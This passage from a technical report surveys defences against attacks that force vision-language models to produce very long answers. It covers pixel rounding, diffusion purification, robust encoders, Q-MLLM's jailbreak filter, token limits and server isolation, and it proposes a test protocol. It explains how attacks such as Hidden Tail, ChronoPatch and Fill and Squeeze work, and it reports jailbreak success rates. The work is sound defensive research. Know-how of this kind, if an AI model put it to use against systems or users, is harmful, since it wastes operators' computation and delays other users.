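An adaptive version of ChronoPatch would run the search on a model that already rounds its inputs. Xing and colleagues did not test this, but the first phase should still work. It uses no gradient and compares entirely different textures, so rounding cannot erase the differences between candidates. Random search found long answers for most images on the undefended model, which suggests many textures would also work after rounding.

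The second phase would probably suffer more, because it relies on small changes near the boundary. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) studied this problem in image classifiers, using attacks that see only the predicted label and move along the boundary between two labels, much as ChronoPatch moves along the boundary between long and short answers. Against a ResNet classifier without preprocessing, a standard attack needed an average change of 3.7 in the $L_2$ norm, compared with 28.5 when the system first resized or compressed the image. Many of the attack's small test changes disappeared in preprocessing, so those queries gave the attacker no information.

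However, Sitawarin and colleagues report that attacks adapted to the preprocessing were as effective as attacks on the classifier alone. They could often identify a common preprocessor with a few hundred queries. If it is rounding, their attack rounds each test image before sending it and calculates the direction from the changes that remain. A similar change to ChronoPatch seems feasible, though answer length may be a noisier signal than a label.

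If this reasoning is right, an attacker who does not adapt the second phase would produce a more visible patch, but the model's answer would not necessarily be shorter. The visibility would help a person inspecting the images, but it would not reduce an automated service's workload. The results on commercial services are consistent with this. Those services probably resize or otherwise process images in ways the attacker did not know, yet 500 queries were enough to lengthen their answers by 38% to 82%.

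## Other defences and the tests they need

Besides rounding pixels, an operator can filter the image in other ways, change the model, or limit how much computation an answer may use. There is little evidence for most of these defences. In their survey, Gu and colleagues list no defence that withstood an adaptive attack on latency in a test.

### Comparing the lengths of two answers

To adapt the feature-squeezing detector to a VLM, the operator could compare the lengths of the answers to an image and to its rounded copy:

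$$s = \left|\ln \frac{L(x)}{L(Q_b(x))}\right|$$

The score is 0 if the answers are equally long and 0.69 if one is twice as long as the other.

No work cited here tests this detector, but the two VLM experiments suggest how well it might work. If Qwen3-VL's clean answers averaged 403 tokens, ChronoPatch raised the average to about 849 and quantization lowered it to about 586, so the ratio of the length before quantization to the length after is 1.45. For VLMInferSlow on Flamingo the ratio is only 1.02, so the detector would almost certainly miss that attack. Even 1.45 could be hard to tell from normal variation, since random noise alone lengthened GIT's answers to clean ImageNet images by 43%.

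Generating the second answer for every request also roughly doubles the computation needed for decoding. The operator could instead wait until an answer passes, say, 600 tokens and only then generate one from the rounded copy. Requests with shorter answers would need no extra decoding, but a typical ChronoPatch request would use 600 + 586 = 1,186 tokens, more than the 849 it uses with no defence. The check would save computation only if the first answer would otherwise have run much longer, or if the alarm let the operator block later requests.

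A faster version could rely on prefill, because models process existing tokens faster than they generate new ones. The operator would give the model the rounded image and the 600 tokens already generated, and a single prefill pass would yield the probability of the end-of-sequence token at every position. If that probability is high at the end of an early sentence, the original image probably kept the answer going. On the small machines that Zhan and colleagues timed, processing 600 tokens would take about as long as generating 15 to 55, plus the time to process the image. The check would miss answers already dominated by repetition, because the repeated text is part of the model's input.

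An attacker who knows about either version of the detector can search for an image that makes the model give a long answer both with and without rounding. He et al. evaded a similar detector on every CIFAR-10 image they tried.

### Removing the perturbation with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noisy images into natural-looking ones. To purify a suspicious image $x'$, the defender first mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

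$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise and may also remove the attacker's perturbation. Suppose $a$ is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8 brightness steps shrinks only to 7.6, but the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 steps and mostly hides it. A smaller $a$ hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. The diffusion model fills in the missing parts with plausible guesses, which may be harmless in a patch of grass but not in the small print of a contract.

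The closest evidence comes from the object-detector test by Monteuuis and others, which covered a purifier called PDM-Pure as well as JPEG compression. According to Gu and colleagues, the four attacks produced between 152 and 300 detections per image on one model before purification and 5 afterwards, the same as for clean images. Two other models gave similar results. As in the JPEG test, nobody measured time or adapted the attacks to the defence.

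For VLMs, the survey lists a purifier based on latent diffusion, which works on a compressed representation of the image, but its developers tested it only against attacks on correctness. Gu and colleagues say it is unknown whether purifiers would work against images that lengthen answers. They are doubtful partly because they regard the harmful content of such images as semantic. That does not seem right for Verbose Images, which contain ordinary pixel perturbations of at most 8 brightness steps. Purifiers are meant to remove this kind of change.

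Purification also has to use less energy than it saves. Duan and colleagues fitted a figure of 2.22 joules per token for Qwen3-VL-8B, so an attack that adds 500 tokens wastes 1,110 joules. If one request in 100 is an attack, a purifier that stopped every attack would have to use less than about 11 joules per image to save energy overall. Rounding pixels easily uses less than that, but a large diffusion model that runs for many steps may not.

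An adaptive attacker could approximate the purifier's gradient and average it over many draws of the noise, as Athalye and colleagues did with other random defences. No purifier would help against an attacker who sends an unperturbed image that naturally calls for a long answer, such as a page of dense text.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common or the median result. Unlike the defences above, it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers within $T$ tokens when someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the clean image. For any attacked image within an $L_2$ distance $r$ of the clean one, the corresponding probability is at least

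$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The guarantee is too weak for the attacks considered here. With $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 brightness steps of noise, the guaranteed probability falls to 50% at $r = 0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58$. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, that is a change of about 0.4 brightness steps per value. Changing every value by 8 steps gives an $L_2$ norm of 12.2, which is 21 times as large. More noise would extend the guarantee, but 64 steps already hides much of the detail in a photograph.

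Smoothing is also poorly suited to saving computation, because 20 noisy copies require 20 answers. Using a single noisy copy takes little computation but provides no useful guarantee, since the operator cannot tell whether its answer is typical. A single copy may also do little against VLMInferSlow, which already selects perturbations that work under added noise.

### Training the image encoder to resist perturbations

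An operator could instead make the encoder less sensitive to small changes. TeCoA and FARE do this by adversarially training CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and many other VLMs. For each labelled image, TeCoA searches for a perturbation that moves the image's vector away from the vector of the right caption, such as "a photo of a dog", and then adjusts the encoder so that the right caption is closest again.

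FARE needs no labels. If $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one, it minimises

$$\sum_x \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \left\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\right\|_2^2$$

The new encoder learns to give an attacked image nearly the same vector that the old encoder gave the clean image. The language model was trained on the old encoder's vectors, so the operator can swap encoders without retraining the language model. A VLM that uses a different encoder needs a robust version of that encoder.

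None of the works cited here tests either method against an efficiency attack on a VLM. Both methods might do well against Luo and colleagues' attack, which steers the encoder's output towards particular targets. They seem less suited to ChronoPatch, whose changes inside the patches can be much larger than the $\epsilon$ used in training. Even a small remaining change in the vectors might trigger a long answer, because the training doesn't address when the language model stops.

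Adversarial training has worked against other kinds of slowdown. Gu and colleagues report defending a language classifier with early exits by training it on sentences in which about 20% of the words had been swapped or replaced by synonyms. This lowered the average exit layer under attack from 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, about where it is for harmless text. But it also lowered accuracy on harmless text by 8 to 18 percentage points, which would be a large loss for a general-purpose VLM.

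### Replacing image features with codebook entries: Q-MLLM

Vector quantization is the least tested of the four operations called quantization. *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds it into a VLM to defend against jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The paper's main model follows LLaVA-1.5. CLIP divides the image into 576 patches and produces a vector for each, plus one for the whole image. After projection, Q-MLLM replaces each patch vector with the nearest of 16,000 entries in one codebook, and the whole-image vector with the nearest of 128 entries in another.

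The language model receives only the patch entries. The 128-entry codebook is a filter for harmful images. To set it up, Zhao and colleagues ran 50 images from each harmful category, such as guns or pornography, and 500 neutral images through the model. If more than 60% of the images assigned to an entry came from one harmful category, the model refuses every later image assigned to that entry.

The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests. ImgJP and VAA use computed perturbations, while FigStep and MM-SafetyBench show the harmful content openly, as text in the picture or as a generated image.

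| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | Q-MLLM (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, up to 8 brightness steps | 58.5% | 100% |
| ImgJP, up to 16 steps | 54.4% | 100% |
| ImgJP, no limit | 26.2% | 100% |
| VAA, no limit | 50.0% | 97.5% |
| FigStep | 43.0% | 96.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 64.8% | 96.5% |

Q-MLLM took 1.18 seconds per request, compared with 1.13 for LLaVA-1.5. Its score on a test for imagined objects fell from 84.1 to 78.2, but rose to 85.9 after training on a better dataset.

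The perfect results against ImgJP are less reassuring than they look. Zhao and colleagues attribute them to the codebook blocking the gradient the attack needs, which is gradient masking. An attacker with no limit on pixel changes can turn the picture into any image, including one of the FigStep images that sometimes work. ImgJP never succeeded even without that limit, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. This suggests that the attack's search failed, although the ImgJP and FigStep tests used different requests.

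A better search is probably possible. Zhao and colleagues approximated a gradient to train the codebooks, and an attacker could approximate one too. Zhao and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee robustness against attacks that use random search, and both VLMInferSlow and the first phase of ChronoPatch work without the model's gradient.

They did not test any efficiency attack. If a perturbation moves enough patch vectors to other codebook entries, the language model receives a different input, and nothing in the design makes it stop generating sooner. Text reaches a language model as discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and Miao and colleagues still found strings that made answers much longer. A codebook therefore makes the attacker's search harder but does not rule out images that work.

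### Hidden Tail and checks on the text

One defence against attacks such as Verbose Images is to check for rambling or repetitive answers. *Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that is hard to detect this way. The model first gives a normal answer, then repeats a special token, such as the marker that opens a turn of conversation, until it reaches the length limit. Chat software usually removes special tokens before displaying the answer, so the user notices only a delay.

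The attack optimises the image to make the model reproduce its answer to the clean image and then write the special token 1,024 times, while giving the end-of-sequence token a low score at every position. The attacker has the model's parameters but does not know what the user will ask, so the optimisation uses 40 questions per image. Zhang and colleagues tested only ten images, each with 20 new questions, using greedy decoding and a limit of 2,048 tokens. GPT-4.1-mini rated the visible answers from 1 to 5.

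| Model | Clean answer (tokens) | Attacked, total | Attacked, visible | Reached the limit | Rating, clean | Rating, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80 | 1,543 | 160 | 72% | 4.72 | 4.75 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 324 | 1,831 | 468 | 84% | 4.67 | 4.29 |
| Gemma3-4B | 212 | 1,495 | 298 | 68% | 4.09 | 3.68 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, the total output was 19.2 times the clean length, and the average response time rose from 2.7 to 49.4 seconds. The visible part was twice as long as a clean answer, but its rating did not fall. Verbose Images, by comparison, reduced Gemma3's rating to 1.59, a drop that a check on text quality would easily detect.

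A filter that reads the raw tokens should catch Hidden Tail almost at once, but one that reads only the displayed answer would miss it, because the tail doesn't appear there. If the visible text contains no repetition, the early-stopping rule that Xing and colleagues tested would end a tail of one repeated token after 42 tokens, instead of an average of about 1,400. An attacker could respond by varying the hidden tokens. Seven special tokens each worked on Qwen2.5-VL, though Zhang and colleagues did not try mixing them.

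The operator could also forbid special tokens that don't belong in an answer by setting their probability to zero. This would remove the hidden tail, but the visible answer might still be long. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the special-token aim and kept the other two, Qwen2.5-VL's answers still averaged 845 tokens, of which 830 were visible. Their rating was 4.52, only slightly below that of clean answers, so a filter based on writing quality might miss many of them.

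Zhang and colleagues tested no defences, and the effect of rounding pixels on their attack is hard to predict. Their main experiments allowed changes of up to 64/255, measured after the model's own preprocessing. If preprocessing divides pixel values by about 0.27, as CLIP's does, the limit is about 17 brightness steps, the same as the gap between levels when pixels are rounded to 4 bits. With a limit an eighth as large, no answer on Qwen2.5-VL reached the maximum length, although answers were still twice as long on average as those for clean images. The attack therefore seems to need fairly large changes, and an image that must make the model produce one specific token hundreds of times could be sensitive to rounding error.

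### Limits on tokens

A hard limit on output length caps the work of decoding however the attacker lengthens the answer, but it does not cap the work of prefill. Gu and colleagues contrast this with detectors, which attackers can learn to evade. In one attack on text-only reasoning models, prompts got past detectors in at least 98.4% of cases, whether the detectors read the input, the output or both. A limit cannot be evaded this way because it does not try to recognise attacks, but it also cuts off harmless answers that exceed it.

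Lower limits on output length reduce the damage from Hidden Tail, but less than proportionally. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, average length rose by only 53% on Qwen2.5-VL, 64% on MiMo-VL and 82% on Gemma3, because some answers stopped before either limit.

Harmless answers vary so much in length that a single output limit does not suit all requests. An operator could set a low limit for captions and a higher one for document analysis, or pause generation at a moderate length and ask the user whether to continue.

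Asking the model to be brief is a weaker defence because, as Gu and colleagues point out, the model may ignore the instruction and a malicious user can remove it. Training can also shorten answers. One method reduced the average reasoning on a set of school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225 with almost no loss of accuracy, but nothing prevents an attack from making the trained model write more.

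### Predicting length and budgeting by user

A server could set a separate length limit for each request. A small model would estimate how long the answer should be, and the server would allow, say, three times that. With an accurate prediction of 80 tokens, a Hidden Tail answer would stop at 240 instead of running to 2,048. The margin has to be generous because predictions will sometimes be wrong. If the predictor uses the image as well as the text, the attacker may be able to fool it along with the VLM. Using only the text prevents this but makes the predictions less accurate.

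PD3F, a defence for text-only models described by Gu and colleagues, estimates the resources each request will need and ends excessive answers early. It raised the number of requests a server could accept under attack by up to 500%. There are apparently no results for it with images.

An attacker can stay just below any per-request limit and send more requests, so operators also need a budget for each user. A common design gives every account an allowance of tokens that refills at a fixed rate. The total is then the same whether the attacker requests a few long answers or many short ones, but the attacker can get around the allowance by opening many accounts.

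*GateDrain* tests this problem with images that a device sends to a larger classifier on a server. Per-source budgets protected registered users but did not limit the total load when the attacker used many identities. Gu and colleagues report that a shared limit on all unregistered users reduced the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, with this limit the server rejected 52.1% of legitimate unregistered requests, up from 2.8%.

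In Hidden Tail, the attacker posts images online, and ordinary people or search tools later pass them to a VLM. Budgets would then count the extra tokens against the victims, and blocking the victims' accounts would not affect the attacker. An operator could block an image that keeps producing answers near the length limit, but only if the system recognises the image after resizing or cropping.

### Isolating long requests on a shared server

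Long answers do not necessarily delay other users much. Older servers processed requests in fixed batches, so a short request had to wait for the longest one in its batch. With continuous batching, the server admits a waiting request as soon as any running request ends. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a text-only model, Qwen3-8B, with 16 requests running at a time. Even when 50–75% of requests came from an attack that lengthens answers, normal users waited only 3–5.7% longer for the first token and about 7% longer for each later token.

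They also prove a limit on the delay. If the server has memory to spare and is less than $1 - 1/B$ busy, where $B$ is the number of requests it can run at once, then one attack request adds at most

$$\frac{T_{\text{prefill}}}{B}$$

to the average wait for a first token. Here $T_{\text{prefill}}$ is the time needed to process the attacker's input. The length of the attacker's answer does not appear in this bound. For $B = 16$, the server has to be less than 94% busy. Lian and colleagues found that slightly longer reasoning caused much longer waits, but on a server where users already waited more than 1,000 seconds, so the two results do not conflict.

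Wang, Fan and colleagues conclude that attacks which only lengthen answers are largely ineffective against modern servers, but their main results are less clear-cut. Under a heavier load, the same kind of attack raised the average wait on Qwen3-8B from 0.15 to 1.80 seconds, and the 99th percentile from 0.27 to 58 seconds. Another existing attack raised the average wait on a DeepSeek model from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds. The operator also pays for the extra tokens, even if no other user has to wait.

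The isolation fails when memory runs out. For every token in a running request, the server stores vectors called keys and values, which later decoding steps read again. In a model with 36 layers and eight sets of keys and values per layer, each with 128 numbers stored at 16 bits, one token takes

$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 147{,}456 \text{ bytes}$$

so an answer of 2,048 tokens occupies about 0.3 GB until it ends. Wang, Fan and colleagues built an attack, Fill and Squeeze, that fills this memory with long answers and then sends smaller requests to keep it full. The server has to hold new requests back and interrupt running ones. With ordinary-looking text prompts, the average wait rose to 11 seconds on Qwen3-8B and 98 seconds on Gemma3-12B.

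Weight quantization can therefore serve as a modest defence. Storing eight billion parameters at 4 bits instead of 16 frees about 12 GB, enough for roughly 40 more answers of 2,048 tokens in this example. Wang, Fan and colleagues did not test quantization, but they found that adding graphics processors, which also adds memory, reduced the delays and eventually neutralised the attack. An attacker could respond by sending more requests.

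"Fill and Squeeze" discusses several other remedies without measuring them. A server could limit how much memory each customer may occupy, or let a small request go ahead when the next one in line needs more memory than is free. Fair queuing, which gives each user a similar share of the server, would also remove most of the waiting, but if applied too strictly it could keep people with legitimately long documents from being served. The paper tested its attack only with text, but the attack is designed to accept any input that produces long answers, so adversarial images could presumably be used too.

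### A protocol for testing quantization

An experiment could resolve most of the uncertainty about quantization by varying the conditions that the existing tests left fixed or did not report.

| What to vary | Settings |
|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-8B, a reasoning model such as MiMo-VL, and the small Flamingo from the VLMInferSlow test |
| Attacks | VLMInferSlow, ChronoPatch before and after refinement, Verbose Images, Hidden Tail |
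| Pixel rounding | None, then every depth from 7 bits to 2 |
| Model precision | 16-bit, 8-bit weights and activations, 4-bit weights |
| Decoding | Greedy, and the developer's recommended settings |
| Length limit | 1,024 and 4,096 tokens |

The tests don't need to cover every combination of pixel depth and model precision. They can vary pixel depth on the 16-bit model and vary model precision on unrounded images. The four attacks cover perturbed and patched images, white-box and query-only attackers, and visible and hidden text. Xing and colleagues cite other attacks that could be tested, including one that makes robot-controlling VLMs reason for too long and one that optimises the image and the prompt together.

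For every image, the experimenter would record the length of four answers, to the clean and the attacked image, each with and without the defence $D$. The increase that remains with the defence in place is

$$R = \frac{L(D(x')) - L(D(x))}{L(D(x))} \times 100\%$$

where $L$ stands for the average over all images. Both the clean and the attacked images go through the defence here, which avoids the unclear baselines of the two existing VLM tests.

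Tests at each bit depth should also compare rounding with random noise of the same average size as the rounding error, which is 4.9 brightness steps at 4 bits. If noise shortens the answers to attacked images just as much, the images are fragile and rounding has no special advantage.

To test model precision, the experimenter would compute attacks on the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the same trained model and run every attack on all three versions. If the 4-bit version resists images made on the 16-bit version but not those made on itself, quantization has only created a mismatch between the two. Hidden Tail would be an informative case because its images are so specific to the model they were computed on. Images computed on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL never made any of five other models reach the limit, including larger and smaller versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

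The adaptive attacker should have the same limits on perturbation size and queries as the ordinary one. White-box attacks would use straight-through gradients for the rounding, and query-based attacks would run their whole search on the defended system. For each image, the experimenter would keep whichever attack produced the longest answer.

Token counts have to include special tokens, or Hidden Tail will appear harmless. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting this count alongside latency. Energy measurements should include the energy used by the defence itself. Tests also need to measure the quality of answers about clean images with the defence in place, including on tasks that require reading small text.

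Reports should give a 95% interval for each result, computed from differences in length between answers to the same image. If these differences have a standard deviation of 300 tokens and clean answers average 400 tokens, estimating $R$ to within 5 percentage points takes about 865 images. VLMInferSlow uses 5,000 queries per image, so each condition would take about 4.3 million queries. The adaptive tests may therefore have to start with fewer images and only the most promising settings.

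Whether a given increase matters also depends on the system around the model. Gu and colleagues calculate that a system misses its deadline only if the attack slows the affected stage by a factor of more than

$$1 + \frac{D_{\max}/T - 1}{f}$$

where $T$ is the normal response time, $D_{\max}$ the deadline and $f$ the share of the normal time spent in that stage. If decoding takes 60% of the time and the deadline is twice the normal response time, the threshold is about 2.7. ChronoPatch's average increase on Qwen3-VL, to 2.3 times the normal length, would stay below it, while the increase on InternVL3, to 4.2 times, would not. A test on a shared server should therefore also measure how long other users wait, both with memory to spare and close to capacity.

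We can reasonably say that quantization blocks an attack if the upper end of the 95% interval for $R$ stays below 10% on every model against the strongest adaptive attacker. The 10% is a judgement, and an operator with plenty of spare capacity might accept a higher threshold. Answers to clean images should also keep their quality and stay within about 5% of their normal length, since a defence could otherwise pass by shortening every answer.

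Average answer length is not enough to judge a defence, because an attacker can try many images and send only those that work. A defence should also let at most 1% of attacked images produce answers more than twice as long as those for the clean images. If none of 1,000 attacked images does so, the true share is probably below 0.3%. The experimenter should retest any that do with new questions, to see whether an attacker could reuse them.
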